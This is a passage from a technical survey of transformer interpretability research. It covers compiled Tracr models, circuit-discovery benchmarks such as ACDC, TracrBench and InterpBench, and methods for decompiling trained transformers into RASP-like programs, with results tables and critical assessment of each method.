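The circuit's small size also depends on manual simplification. A layer 3 head repeats and amplifies the work of layer 2, so the researchers removed layer 3's contribution and scaled up the layer 2 output. To justify this, they replaced the layer 3 contribution in the full model with a multiple of the layer 2 output. This raised the loss about a sixth as much as deleting the contribution did, so the two are largely but not entirely redundant. The circuit's six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts left out of the description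 have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could have traced the circuit without examples of the task.

They also report that their circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing. Replacing a component with its average is a weaker test than replacing it with its value on a random input, and the stronger test was much harder to pass in early experiments. Some of the circuits also fail when researchers swap values that the explanation treats as equivalent. To check whether the circuits matter outside of isolation, the team deleted each one from the otherwise intact model, which severely damaged performance on the circuit's task.

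Sparse training may also make individual weights easier to explain. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models appear interpretable, far more than in dense models. This is compatible with the pruning theorem, which shows only that a single matrix need not reveal what a model does. However, OpenAI estimates that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability.

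### When several mechanisms compete

In a larger language model, one correct circuit may not explain the output. *Failure by Interference* studies why models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters still make mistakes with balanced parentheses. It finds that many attention heads and MLP units make separate predictions. Some promote the right token across a wide range of inputs, while others are unreliable and add noise. The model makes an error when the unreliable components outweigh the reliable ones. Increasing the reliable components' contribution substantially improved performance.

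An attention plot could show a head attending to the right bracket even though the model outputs the wrong one. To explain the error, a researcher has to measure how much each component contributes to the final scores, including components whose output carries no useful information about brackets.

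## Compiling the programs into weights and testing tools on them

Researchers have no record of a trained bracket model's true mechanism, so they can't check conflicting explanations against it. But a compiled model's weights are generated from a known program, so researchers can run an interpretability tool on the model and compare the tool's output with the program.

### Six steps from program to weights

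The `frac_prevs` program, which computes the running fraction of "x", first marks each "x" in a variable called `is_x` and then averages the marks. Lindner and colleagues describe how Tracr compiles it in six steps:

1. Tracr draws the program as a graph. The tokens and the position numbers are the starting nodes, and each operation adds another. `is_x` depends on the tokens, and `frac_prevs` depends on `is_x` and the position numbers.
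2. It lists the values that each node can take. The list is finite because the user sets the vocabulary and the maximum length in advance. For inputs of up to three tokens, `is_x` can be 0 or 1, and `frac_prevs` can be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1. For some programs the list includes values that never occur.
3. It translates each node separately into an MLP block or an attention head.
4. It assigns the blocks to layers, based on the longest chain of operations leading to each one. Tracr uses rules of thumb here, so the model is correct but sometimes has more layers than it needs.
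5. It gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, at right angles to all the others. No other variable can use them in any layer, even if the program needs the variable only once.
6. It writes the weight matrices. To do so, it merges blocks that share a layer and splits each QK and OV matrix into the smaller matrices that standard transformer code expects.

Until the last step of compilation, the model is written in an intermediate language called Craft, which labels every dimension with its meaning, such as `tokens:x`. These labels are the ground truth for testing any tool that looks for variables in the residual stream.

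The finished `frac_prevs` model has a residual stream of 14 dimensions. The input embeddings take up 12 of them, including dimensions for the tokens and positions and one that always holds a 1. The other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. On "xacx" they change as follows:

| After | `is_x` | `frac_prevs` |
|---|---|---|
| Input embedding | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| First attention step | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
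| First MLP layer | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Second attention step | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |
| Second MLP layer | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |

Half of these components do nothing. The first attention step is idle, as in the compiled sort, because the program needs an MLP layer first, and the last MLP layer has nothing left to compute.

### How a compiled model stores and compares variables

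Tracr stores a variable either as a one-hot code, with one dimension for each possible value, or as a scalar, with a single dimension. The programmer chooses, and one-hot is the default.

Averaging works with scalars. The marks 1, 0 and 0 average to 1/3, the fraction the program needs. But if a head averaged the one-hot vectors for "a" and "c", it would get half of each, which does not represent any token. Tracr therefore lets a head copy one-hot values only if it never selects more than one position. The second head of the sorting program meets this condition because it fetches a single element.

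Tracr requires one-hot variables for selection. The QK matrix can then be a table with a 1 for every pair of values that meets the selection rule and a 0 for every other pair.

Tracr then gives the BOS token half a point and multiplies all the scores by 100 to keep attention off unselected positions, as described for counting. At the "a" in "xacx", the first "x" and the "a" score 100, BOS scores 50 and the last two tokens score 0. BOS gets e⁻⁵⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻²², times as much attention as a selected token, so the pattern is effectively binary. When a rule selects nothing, the half point still lets BOS take nearly all the attention. `selector_width` needs BOS to share the attention equally, so Tracr gives BOS a full point in that case.

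An MLP layer with one-hot input and output works as a lookup table, with a hidden unit for each possible input value whose outgoing weights write the matching output. With two inputs, it needs a unit for every pair of values, so variables with 10 and 20 values need 200 units. For scalars, the layer finds which interval the input falls in and writes the output for that interval. Tracr uses the list of possible values from the second step to place the boundaries between intervals. An input that can only be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1 needs four boundaries.

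Lindner and colleagues suggest using compiled models to check what probes measure. Suppose a researcher trains a linear probe to detect whether the current token is "x". The probe will succeed at the input, because `tokens:x` already holds the answer. But the averaging head reads `is_x`, which the model computes later, in its first MLP layer. The probe therefore detects the right information in a place the head does not use, and in a trained model the researcher might never notice this.

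### Compressing the residual stream

Trained models probably do not reserve separate dimensions for every variable. To make compiled models more realistic, and to study how variables share space, Lindner and colleagues squeezed two of them into fewer dimensions. They froze all the compiled weights and trained a single matrix W. Every component writes to the smaller residual stream through W and reads from it through the transpose of W. Training minimised

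$$L = L_{\text{out}} + \sum_i \lVert h_i - \hat{h}_i \rVert^2$$

where $L_{\text{out}}$ is the error in the final answer, $h_i$ is the output of the original model at layer i and $\hat{h}_i$ is that of the compressed model. The second term penalises the compressed model for reaching the answer by a different route.

W assigns each original dimension a direction in the smaller space. If two directions overlap, writing to one variable also changes what components read from the other. Storing more variables than there are dimensions, despite this interference, is called superposition. The interference does the least harm to variables that are rarely active together.

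The `frac_prevs` model worked essentially as well with 6 dimensions as with 14, and got worse below that. Lindner and colleagues examined a version with 8 dimensions to see what W had kept:

- `tokens:x`, `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, which the program needs, mostly had dimensions to themselves.
- The dimensions for "a", "b" and "c" had disappeared. The program only has to know that these tokens are not "x".
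- The position numbers remained but overlapped. Only one of them is active at each position, so they interfere little.
- The directions for `tokens:x` and `is_x` partly coincided, presumably because the two variables carry almost the same information.

Principal component analysis, a standard compression method, keeps the directions along which the data vary most. It did not separate useful variables from useless ones, because it uses no information about the task.

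The compressed model for the sorting program sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original compiled model. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, so the compressed model was doing something different internally. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to `target_pos`, the variable that holds each element's rank. The compiled model stores it as a one-hot code, whereas the compressed model seemed to store it as a magnitude along a single dimension.

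That explanation is probably incomplete. To fill output position 1 from four elements, the second head has to select the element with rank 1 from ranks 0 to 3. If the rank were a scalar, the head would favour rank 0 or rank 3, for the same reason that scalars could not match character counts to line widths in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model sorts almost perfectly, so it must be using something besides a scalar rank, but the paper does not identify what.

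After the encoding changes, Tracr's labels are no longer ground truth for the compressed model. If the model stores rank as a magnitude along one direction, a test based on the labels would mark a tool wrong for correctly reporting this, because the labels list a separate dimension for each rank. The same test would give full marks to a tool that merely reproduced the labels. A test that covers only which heads and MLP layers matter might still be valid, since compression leaves those components in place, but someone would have to check that they still do the same jobs.

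### Automated circuit discovery on two compiled models

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) used two Tracr models to test ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). ACDC treats a model as a graph whose nodes are parts such as heads and MLP layers. An edge connects two nodes if one can take the other's output as input. Working backwards from the model's output, ACDC replaces what each node's incoming edges carry, one edge at a time, and measures how much the output changes. If the change is below a threshold, it removes the edge permanently. The remaining edges form the proposed circuit.

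The replacement can be zero or the value the edge carries on a different input. Conmy and colleagues tried both replacements on `frac_prevs`, whose true circuit has 10 edges, and on a program that reverses a list, whose circuit has 15. They compared ACDC with two older methods. Subnetwork Probing (SP) uses gradient descent to learn which components it can switch off, and Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP) ranks components by a gradient-based estimate of their importance.

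A higher threshold keeps fewer edges, so the researchers tried a range of settings for each method. They plotted the share of true edges found against the share of false edges included and measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is 1 for a perfect method.

| Program | Replacement | ACDC | HISP | SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of "x" | value from another input | 0.679 | 0.679 | 0.525 |
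| Fraction of "x" | zero | 1.000 | 0.679 | 0.829 |
| Reversal | value from another input | 0.200 | 0.577 | 0.193 |
| Reversal | zero | 1.000 | 0.577 | 0.801 |

When ACDC replaced activations with zeros, it recovered both circuits exactly at every threshold. When it replaced them with values from other inputs, it did poorly, especially on reversal. The paper's main text ranks ACDC first on reversal in that setting, but its results table gives HISP a much higher score. Random guessing normally gives an AUC of about 0.5, but a lower score here does not mean that ACDC preferred wrong edges, because the researchers filled the gaps between points on the curve pessimistically.

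The low scores may arise because a swap has no effect when the edge carries the same value on both inputs. The constant 1 is the same on every input, and the reversal program starts by computing the input's length, which is the same for any two inputs of equal length. ACDC had the same problem with position numbers, missing the components that depend only on position until Conmy and colleagues randomised the position information in the swapped inputs. The program needs such edges, so leaving them out counts as an error, even though they carry no information that varies across the data.

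Compiled weights also make zeros look better than they are. Cutting an unused edge in a compiled model has no effect at all, while cutting a used one usually has a large effect, so almost any threshold separates them. The same setting did worse on language models, where the comparison was with circuits that researchers had found by hand:

| Language task | ACDC with values from another input | ACDC with zeros |
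|---|---|---|
| Completing the documentation of a Python function | 0.982 | 0.906 |
| Naming the person who receives an object (IOI) | 0.869 | 0.539 |
| Choosing a year later than a given one | 0.853 | 0.701 |

Someone who tuned ACDC on the compiled models alone would choose zeros and get worse results on all three language tasks.

### A larger supply of programs

Two models are too few for a fair comparison of methods, and RASP programs are slow to write. *TracrBench* provides 121 programs with their compiled weights. Thurnherr and Scheurer asked GPT-4 to write each program from a description, then ran five checks on the result. The program had to run, give correct outputs on 1,000 test inputs of up to ten elements, pass Tracr's validator and compile without errors. The compiled transformer then had to give correct outputs on the same 1,000 inputs. GPT-4 wrote 49 correct programs, and the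 researchers wrote the rest by hand.

They also measured how well language models write RASP. They used 20 of the programs as examples in the prompt and the other 101 as the test, with up to five attempts at each. The best model, GPT-4-turbo, solved 57 of the 101. It solved 96 percent of the same tasks in Python, so the algorithms were not the obstacle. Its successes were mostly short programs, so its score was only 0.29 out of 1 when the researchers weighted each success by the number of RASP operations. All the models date from 2024, so these results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

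Most programs in the collection use 3 to 10 RASP operations, and the longest uses 43. The largest compiled transformer has 2.7 million parameters. The models vary enough to test a tool, but they all still have the unusual weights that Tracr produces.

### Training realistic weights around a known circuit

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) keeps the programs but replaces the compiled weights with trained ones. Of its 86 models, 85 implement Tracr programs, including 59 from TracrBench, and one implements a simplified circuit for the IOI task. Some of the programs compute the fraction of "x", the histogram, or the running difference between the shares of opening and closing brackets. Another counts how many elements are smaller than each element, which is the first half of the RASP sort. Many of the others transform each element separately, for example by squaring it, and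 need no attention.

For each program, the researchers trained a new transformer with up to four heads per layer. They chose at random which of these heads should do the work of the compiled model's heads, and the others were supposed to play no part. The training method, strict interchange intervention training (SIIT), has three parts. For the fraction of "x", with the inputs "xacx" and "aaxa", they work like this:

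- The model runs normally on "xacx" and has to output 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.
- The researchers run "xacx" again but replace the first MLP layer's output with its output on "aaxa". In the compiled model, `is_x` then becomes 0, 0, 1, 0, and the output becomes 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4. The new model has to give the same output after the same swap.
- They run "xacx" with the output of an unused head taken from "aaxa". The answer has to stay at 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

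An earlier method, interchange intervention training (IIT), lacks the third part. Gupta and colleagues trained models with both methods and found that components outside the circuit often affected the answer in the IIT models.

The resulting weights look much more like those of an ordinary trained model. For the task of computing the fraction of "x", Gupta and colleagues compared the distributions of weights in one MLP matrix using KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The divergence between the ordinary model and the compiled model was 6.87, compared with only 0.16 between the ordinary model and the SIIT model. They also ran ACDC on all three kinds of model and replaced the outputs of the components it rejected with their averages. Across ACDC thresholds, the resulting accuracy in SIIT models had a correlation of 0.80 with that in ordinary models, compared with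 0.57 for compiled models.

### How certain the circuits are

The trained models need their own check because their circuits result from training. When Gupta and colleagues swapped or averaged components outside the circuit one at a time, it had almost no effect. When they averaged all of these components at once, accuracy fell to zero on the fraction of "x" and to 52.5 percent on the bracket difference, counting an error of less than 0.05 as correct. Most of the models that choose among categories did better, and several stayed above 90 percent accuracy.

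Gupta and colleagues note that numerical outputs are more sensitive, and that changing many components at once can push a model outside its usual range. They also report that accuracy on the fraction of "x" rises to 84.1 percent with a tolerance of 0.25 and 98.9 percent with 0.5. These higher figures are weak evidence of accuracy because the fraction lies between 0 and 1, so a model that always answered 0.5 would never be off by more than 0.5.

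A likely cause is that SIIT changed only one unused component at a time. Each component could then keep a small influence on the answer, below the tolerance, and these influences could add up. The researchers later added 69 models, and for these they changed a random half of the unused components together, which should discourage such a buildup. One of the 69, the histogram model, answers every test input correctly, and swaps outside its circuit leave the answer unchanged 99.6 percent of the time.

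For the fraction of "x" and the bracket difference, the benchmark's circuit describes what each component does when the rest of the model runs normally, but it doesn't fully explain how the model gets its answer. If a tool finds some contribution from outside the circuit, that finding might be correct.

### How circuit-finding methods rank

The benchmark was first used to compare five methods on 16 models. The methods included ACDC, SP and edge SP, a variant of SP that learns which edges to switch off instead of which components. The fourth, edge attribution patching (EAP), uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing each edge, for all edges at once, which is much faster than cutting them one by one. The fifth, EAP-IG, refines EAP by averaging the gradients over several points between the original value and its replacement.

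Gupta and colleagues computed an AUC for each method on each model. The effect size below is the probability that a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score from the other method, so 0.5 means no difference:

| ACDC compared with | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| SP | 0.742 | 0.0004 |
| EAP-IG | 0.555 | 0.10 |
| Edge SP | 0.541 | 0.028 |

ACDC clearly beat EAP and SP. The result for SP is new, because Conmy and colleagues had found ACDC and SP about equally good on language models. Those tests relied on circuits that people had found by hand, and Gupta and colleagues show that such circuits can be unreliable. In GPT-2 small, some components outside the accepted IOI circuit affect the answer more than some inside it. However, the new comparison also put SP at a disadvantage. SP chooses only components, so the researchers counted every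 edge between two chosen components as part of its circuit, including edges that the true circuit lacks.

The differences between ACDC, EAP-IG and edge SP are too small to rank them. The paper calls ACDC significantly better than edge SP and EAP-IG "as good as" ACDC, but the measured gap between ACDC and EAP-IG is slightly larger than the gap between ACDC and edge SP. Sixteen models are too few to show that two methods are equal. The p-value of 0.028 for ACDC against edge SP comes from one of ten pairwise comparisons, and it would not be significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

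The training method may have affected the ranking too. Gupta and colleagues trained the models until every swap in the validation data gave the right result, and found that the gradients had become very small. They suggest this may be partly why SP and EAP, which rely on gradients, did badly. Ordinary training rarely goes that far, so both methods might do better on ordinary models.

### Putting a program into a language model

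All the models so far perform a single task. Vergara-Browne and Soto tried to place compiled programs inside GPT-2-large, which also has to keep its ability to predict ordinary text. They compiled a Shuffle-Dyck checker and a program that counts x's, both with causal attention, and trained the language model on three goals together:

- It should answer the task correctly.
- A linear map should turn its residual stream into that of the compiled model, layer by layer.
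- Its predictions on ordinary text should stay close to those of the original GPT-2-large.

To make the model rely on the program's variables, the researchers also intervened after the last layer they matched to the compiled model. They kept the part of the residual stream that encodes the variables and replaced the rest with values from another training example. Later layers could then get reliable information about the input only from the variables.

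On strings like those in training, the model reached 99.9 percent accuracy on Shuffle-Dyck and 99.2 percent on counting. Ordinary fine-tuning did slightly better on both tasks, with a perfect score on Shuffle-Dyck. Neither method noticeably harmed prediction of ordinary text. The model uses the dimensions that encode the program's variables, since adding noise to them hurt performance much more than adding noise in random directions.

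On unfamiliar Shuffle-Dyck strings, the injected program was a clear advantage:

| Test strings | Injected program | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Almost balanced | 96.6% | 75.3% |
| Three times as long | 98.5% | 88.6% |
| With an additional type of bracket | 99.1% | 84.3% |

The last row is puzzling because the compiled checker keeps a balance only for the bracket types in its list, so it has no variable for a new type. Either the model learned something beyond the program, or the balances it already had were enough to classify most of the test strings.

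Counting did not improve in the same way. Both versions failed on longer strings. The injected version scored 21.9 percent on strings containing only x's, compared with 33.3 percent for fine-tuning, although the counting program should have no trouble with such strings. Accuracy was 4.6 percent when "z" replaced "y". Each experiment used one random seed, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

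The results only partly support Vergara-Browne and Soto's hope that models like these can serve as benchmarks with a known mechanism. The training fixes which variables the residual stream should hold after each layer, but not which heads compute them, so there is no ground truth for a tool like ACDC to recover. The counting model also departs from its program on simple inputs, so its variables are a reliable guide only for strings close to those in training.

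### Whether compiled models are realistic enough

Compiled weights differ from learned ones in ways that a tool could exploit. Most of them are zero, each variable lies along its own axis, and unused components do nothing. A tool that only listed the active dimensions would explain much of `frac_prevs` but be useless on a language model. RASP programs also produce definite outputs, whereas many components of language models only make certain tokens more or less likely, so a compiled model can't test whether a tool can explain those components.

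Rotating the residual stream removes one of these differences. Lindner and colleagues mention it as a simple way to disguise a compiled model. If we rotate the plane of `is_x` and `frac_prevs` by 45 degrees, a mark of 1 changes from (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71). Compiled models have no layer normalisation, so we can adjust the weights to undo the rotation wherever a component reads from the stream, and the output stays exactly the same. We still have the ground truth because we know where each variable went. Tools that read one dimension at a time no longer work, but the rotation leaves the variables at right angles and the idle components idle.

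Compression and retraining make a model more realistic but leave researchers less certain of its mechanism. Compression makes variables overlap, but it also changed how the sorting model encoded ranks, and Gupta and colleagues point out that it doesn't fill the empty components. SIIT produces natural-looking weights throughout the model, but its circuits can be no more reliable than the swaps used to train them.

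*TracrBench* defends plain compiled models differently, arguing that a method that can interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret compiled ones. Compiled models would then be suitable for testing methods, though not for developing them. ACDC is a counterexample. With values swapped in from other inputs, it scored 0.982 on the Python documentation task but 0.200 on compiled list reversal. Gupta and colleagues reason similarly that a method that fails on their small models will not give faithful results on large ones, but the small gradients in SIIT models are a reason to doubt this.

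Lindner and colleagues are more cautious, describing tests on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation" and adding that some methods may depend on properties that only real models have. Researchers therefore need to find out why a method failed before they reject it. ACDC, for example, may fail because of the replacement values chosen, which can be changed. The field has not agreed on a better standard, and Barez and colleagues still list evaluation and benchmarking among its open problems in 2026.

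Running a tool on several versions of the same program can help show why it fails. The program for the fraction of "x" already exists as a compiled model, a compressed one and an SIIT model, and a rotated version is easy to make. If a tool works on the compiled version but fails on the rotated one, it depends on the axes. If it works on the rotated version but not the compressed one, overlapping variables are the likely problem, provided someone has checked how the compressed model encodes them.

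## Recovering a program from a trained model

Tracr turns a program into weights, while explaining a trained model means starting from the weights and writing down the program they run. Some researchers have trained a second network to translate compiled weights back into RASP. Others have built transformers that can learn only readable programs, or have rewritten an ordinary transformer as a program and removed the unnecessary parts.

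### Learning to reverse the compiler

In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) generated about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines, compiled each one with Tracr, and trained a decompiler on the pairs of weights and code. The decompiler's design comes from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, which converts one kind of sequence into another. The decompiler takes the weight matrices as input, one token per matrix, and outputs RASP.

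They tested the decompiler on 1,000 new programs in two ways. In the first, it predicted each piece of code given the correct code up to that point. In the second, it was given only its own earlier output.

| Result | Given the correct code so far | Given its own code so far |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the original program | 30% | 26% |
| Compiles | 60% | 91% |
| Same outputs as the original | 41% | 73% |

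The paper's main figure, over 30 percent exact, comes from the first test. The second test is more relevant because a researcher studying an unknown model has no correct code to supply.

A program with the right outputs may use a different method from the original. In a sample of 10,000 generated programs, about 60 percent gave the same outputs on 1,000 test inputs as at least one other program in the dataset. Some differences are harmless. For example, one program took the absolute value of a number where another replaced negative numbers with zero, but the number was a count and so never negative. The decompiler therefore recovers the original method somewhere between 26 and 73 percent of the time.

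Success on compiled weights doesn't carry over to learned ones. Thurnherr and Riesen point out that compiled weights are mostly zero, while learned weights are dense and have no obvious structure. Even rotating the residual stream of a compiled model would change most of the weights that read from it or write to it, and the decompiler was never trained on rotated models. The decompiler would still produce a program for such weights. A researcher could check whether the program gives the same outputs as the model, but not whether it computes them the same way.

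Better training data is hard to get. Thurnherr and Riesen suggest using compressed Tracr models, whose weights are partly learned. But compression changed how the sorting model stored ranks, so the original program might no longer be a correct label. Similarly, a program might be the wrong label for a transformer trained normally on its outputs, because the transformer may learn another algorithm. The method is also hard to scale, because the decompiler has about a thousand times as many parameters as the transformers it can decompile. At that ratio, a language model with 124 million parameters would need a decompiler with more than 100 billion.

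### Transformers that can only learn programs

*Learning Transformer Programs* restricts the model before training, so that every possible result of training corresponds to a program:

- The residual stream consists of separate variables. Each component chooses which variables to read and stores its output as a new one, so it cannot overwrite anything.
- A categorical attention head pairs each value of one variable with exactly one value of another. It attends to the nearest position that matches, or to the BOS token if none does.
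- A numerical attention head adds up the values at all matching positions instead of averaging them, which gives the model a built-in `selector_width`.
- An MLP layer reads two variables and works as a lookup table.

These choices are all-or-nothing, but training changes parameters in small steps. A technique called Gumbel-Softmax makes the choices trainable by giving each option a weight. The model adds random noise to each option's score, divides the result by a number called the temperature and applies softmax. With scores of 1 and 0 and no noise, a temperature of 3 gives weights of 0.58 and 0.42. Both options then affect the output, so training can raise the score of the one that helps more. At a temperature of 0.01, the first option gets almost all the weight.

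The researchers lowered the temperature from 3 to 0.01 during training, then kept only the highest-scoring option for each choice. A converter translated the resulting model into Python code that computes exactly the same function, with `if` statements for the attention heads and tables for the MLP layers.

The best programs had the following accuracies per token. The researchers also trained models without numerical variables, which could not use the built-in counting.

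| Task | Longest input | Accuracy | Accuracy without numerical variables | Lines of Python, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 8 | 100% | 83.20% | 160 |
| Double histogram | 8 | 98.40% | 55.89% | 423 |
| Most frequent tokens, in order | 8 | 75.69% | 64.13% | 666 |
| Sorting | 8 | 99.83% | 99.99% | 635 |
| Dyck-1 | 16 | 99.30% | 99.43% | 892 |
| Dyck-2 | 16 | 99.09% | 99.17% | 733 |

The histogram result is unsurprising, since one numerical head can do the whole task. The results for sorting and bracket checking are more revealing, because models for those tasks did just as well without numerical variables. The RASP programs for both tasks depend on counts, so the learned programs probably use other methods.

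The architecture makes the RASP method of sorting difficult. That method ranks each number by selecting every smaller number, but a categorical head can pair it with only one. One learned program of about 300 lines contains a head that attends to a 1 when filling the first positions and to a 4 when filling later ones. If that number is in the list, the head makes it a more likely output at that position. Rules like this work for short lists of small numbers, where a 1 usually comes early in the sorted list. The code describes the model exactly, but a reader still has to work out why hundreds of lines of such rules produce a sorted list.

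Part of the Dyck-2 program detects an opener followed immediately by a closer of the wrong type, such as the "{)" in "({)}". This part misses the error in "({}}", where the mismatched "(" and final "}" are not adjacent. Other parts of the program might catch it, but the test would hardly show whether they do, because only about 6 percent of first errors in random strings of two bracket types are of this kind. Even a program that missed them all would soon reach another error that it could detect.

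Accuracy fell when the researchers trained new models with the maximum input length and vocabulary size both doubled from 8 to 16. Standard transformers also got worse, but in the hardest setting their accuracy was more than 50 percentage points higher. The new models were trained on the longer inputs, so the drop reflects difficulty in learning rather than a failure of length generalisation.

To locate the difficulty, the researchers set some of the starting weights to a known solution for reversing a string. When these weights included all the attention choices and the MLP layer's choice of inputs, three training runs reached accuracies of 99.9, 99.9 and 80.8 percent. Accuracy was 94 to 95 percent when the MLP layer's inputs had to be learned, but 20 percent or less when the second attention head's inputs had to be learned. The architecture could therefore express a good solution, but the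 attention patterns were hard to learn.

*Adaptive Transformer Programs* (Lai-Dang, Kang and Son, 2025) extends the framework to address its limits on what models can express and how easily they train. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) changes the framework more radically. In its Discrete Transformer, every variable is a single number, each attention head copies one number from one position, and each part of an MLP layer combines two numbers.

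To write the program, Zhang and colleagues first test whether a head always attends a fixed distance back or always picks the largest or smallest value in a window. They then use symbolic regression, an automated search for formulas, to describe each part of the MLP layers. The search recovered the correct formula for deciding whether the last two bits contain an odd number of 1s. Unlike the Python conversion, the search produces an approximation that someone has to check against the model.

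A head that copies a single number is easy to describe, but it cannot do the averaging that most of the counting and bracket programs rely on. Once training has made the attention fully discrete, Hahn's theorem about hard attention applies, so the model cannot recognise Dyck-1 for all input lengths.

### Rewriting an ordinary transformer

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) started with standard transformers trained in the usual way, because programs from restricted architectures are not evidence of what an ordinary transformer learns. They translated these models into a new dialect of RASP called D-RASP (Decompiled RASP). Its `select` gives each pair of positions a score instead of a yes or no, and its `aggregate` applies softmax to the scores, as an attention head does.

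The translation uses the fact that the residual stream starts as a sum. If t is the one-hot vector for the token at a position and p the one-hot vector for the position itself, the stream holds Et + Pp, where E and P are the model's embedding matrices. A head with QK matrix W then scores position j from position i as

$$(E t_i + P p_i)^{T}\, W\, (E t_j + P p_j)$$

Multiplying this out gives four terms, one for each combination of token and position. The token-token term contains the matrix $E^{T} W E$, a table with a row and a column for every token, like those Urdshals and Urdshals inspected in sorting models. Each term becomes one `select` line. The head's output splits into a part that carries tokens and a part that carries positions, and these parts become new variables for later layers. The width of the residual stream no longer matters, because the program works with tokens and positions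 instead of the model's own dimensions.

Layer normalisation gets in the way because it divides each vector by the spread of its own entries, which depends on all the parts together. Huang and colleagues therefore replace the varying divisor with a constant:

$$\frac{x-\bar{x}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\epsilon}}\,\gamma+\beta \quad\longrightarrow\quad (x-\bar{x})\,\gamma'+\beta$$

They prove that if this replacement changes nothing, the D-RASP program has exactly the same outputs as the transformer. In practice, they learn the constants and check how closely the program's outputs match the transformer's.

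The resulting program is exact but can be very long. With four heads per layer, each layer keeps every existing variable and adds a version of it from each head, which multiplies the number of variables by five. Each of these also gets its own MLP output, which doubles the total. The number of variables therefore grows tenfold with each layer, and the number of `select` lines grows with the square of the number of variables. For the task of finding the most frequent character, a one-layer model became a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer model became one of 16,201,616.

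### Reducing it to a few lines

To shorten the program, Huang and colleagues give each connection a gate and train all the gates together to keep the outputs close to the original model's with as few gates open as possible. When a gate closes, a learned constant replaces whatever the connection carried. They first prune connections between whole heads and MLP layers, then individual paths, and finally the separate `select` terms, so they never have to write out all 16 million lines.

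The researchers then try to replace the remaining learned operations with simple ones from a library, such as "attend wherever the key equals the query" and "keep only the largest entry". In the finished programs, library operations account for 34 percent of the `select` steps, 30 percent of the steps that turn variables into output scores and 19 percent of the elementwise operations. The researchers explain the rest by inspecting tables or trying sample inputs, so this last step is often manual.

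A decompilation counts as successful if the program matches the model on at least 90 percent of inputs, and the researchers keep the shortest program that does. To match on an input, the program must make the same prediction as the model at every position that counts in training. For lists of 70 numbers, the sorting program must therefore agree with the model on about 99.85 percent of tokens, if errors are independent. The criterion is much easier to meet when each input has only one yes-or-no answer, since guessing would match half the time.

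A more serious limitation of the criterion is that a model that is nearly always right will match any correct program, whatever method the program uses. A counting sort, for instance, would match a model that searches for the next larger number. The case that an extracted program works like the model therefore depends on where the program's parts come from. Its tables come from the model's weights and its lines follow paths through the model, which is good evidence. The evidence is weaker where the researchers fit new MLPs to replace the original one, because the new MLPs might reach the same answers in another way. Swapping intermediate values between inputs, as in causal scrubbing, would test more directly whether the program and the model work alike.

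### Three extracted programs

On the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, both the 56-line program and the 16-million-line program shrank to three lines. The first line averages the token vectors with equal attention, the second uses the averages as output scores, and the third predicts the token with the highest score. In "hello", with one token before the string and a separator after it, "l" makes up 2/7 of the input and every other token 1/7, so the program predicts "l".

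The program uses the inventory method from the histogram task but omits the last step, turning shares into counts, because the model only has to find the largest share. The program therefore doesn't show that trained transformers can compute exact counts.

In the sorting task, the model receives a list of distinct numbers and a separator, SEP, and writes the sorted list followed by an end token. The extracted program uses the same rule as McDougall's sorting head, in which each number attends to the next larger one. The program also has to determine when to stop. For the list 10, 15, 4, 9, the last number it writes is 15. No number in the list is larger, so the attention from 15 spreads over many tokens.

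At each step, an elementwise operation turns the attention result into a definite answer. If one number clearly dominates, the operation keeps only that number; otherwise it outputs the end token. McDougall's model always sorted lists of the same length, so it did not need this operation.

The decompiled one-layer, one-head model correctly sorted every test list of 51 to 150 numbers, but only 97.8 percent of lists of up to 50. This fits McDougall's observation about large jumps. The vocabulary has only 150 numbers, so neighbouring numbers in a long sorted list are close together, and large jumps occur mainly in short lists.

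The bracket program is for D4, the set of balanced strings over one pair of brackets with nesting up to depth four. The model sees only valid strings and predicts which symbols may come next. The extracted program has four lines. It averages the tokens so far with equal attention, applies an elementwise operation to the shares of openers, closers and BOS, and uses the results as output scores. The operation follows three rules:

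- An opener may come next if openers minus closers is less than four times the BOS share.
- A closer may come next if there are more openers than closers.
- The string may end if the two are equal.

BOS occurs exactly once, so four times its share corresponds to a difference of four brackets, whatever the length. On "(((())))" the values are:

| Prefix after BOS | Openers minus closers | Four times BOS | What may come next |
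|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 0 | 4 | opener or end |
| (((( | 4/5 | 4/5 | closer |
| (((() | 3/6 | 4/6 | opener or closer |
| (((()))) | 0 | 4/9 | opener or end |

As the string grows, all the shares shrink, so the MLP layer has to detect smaller differences. After 150 brackets, one bracket changes the difference by only 1/151. This may be why the model's accuracy fell from 100 percent to 98.3 percent on strings of more than 100 brackets.

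The program also predicts correctly only on valid strings. On "())(", it would allow the string to end, because the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal. The Dyck-1 program needs its second layer to detect that the balance was negative earlier in the string, but training only on valid strings does not reward a model for learning this check.

### When decompilation works

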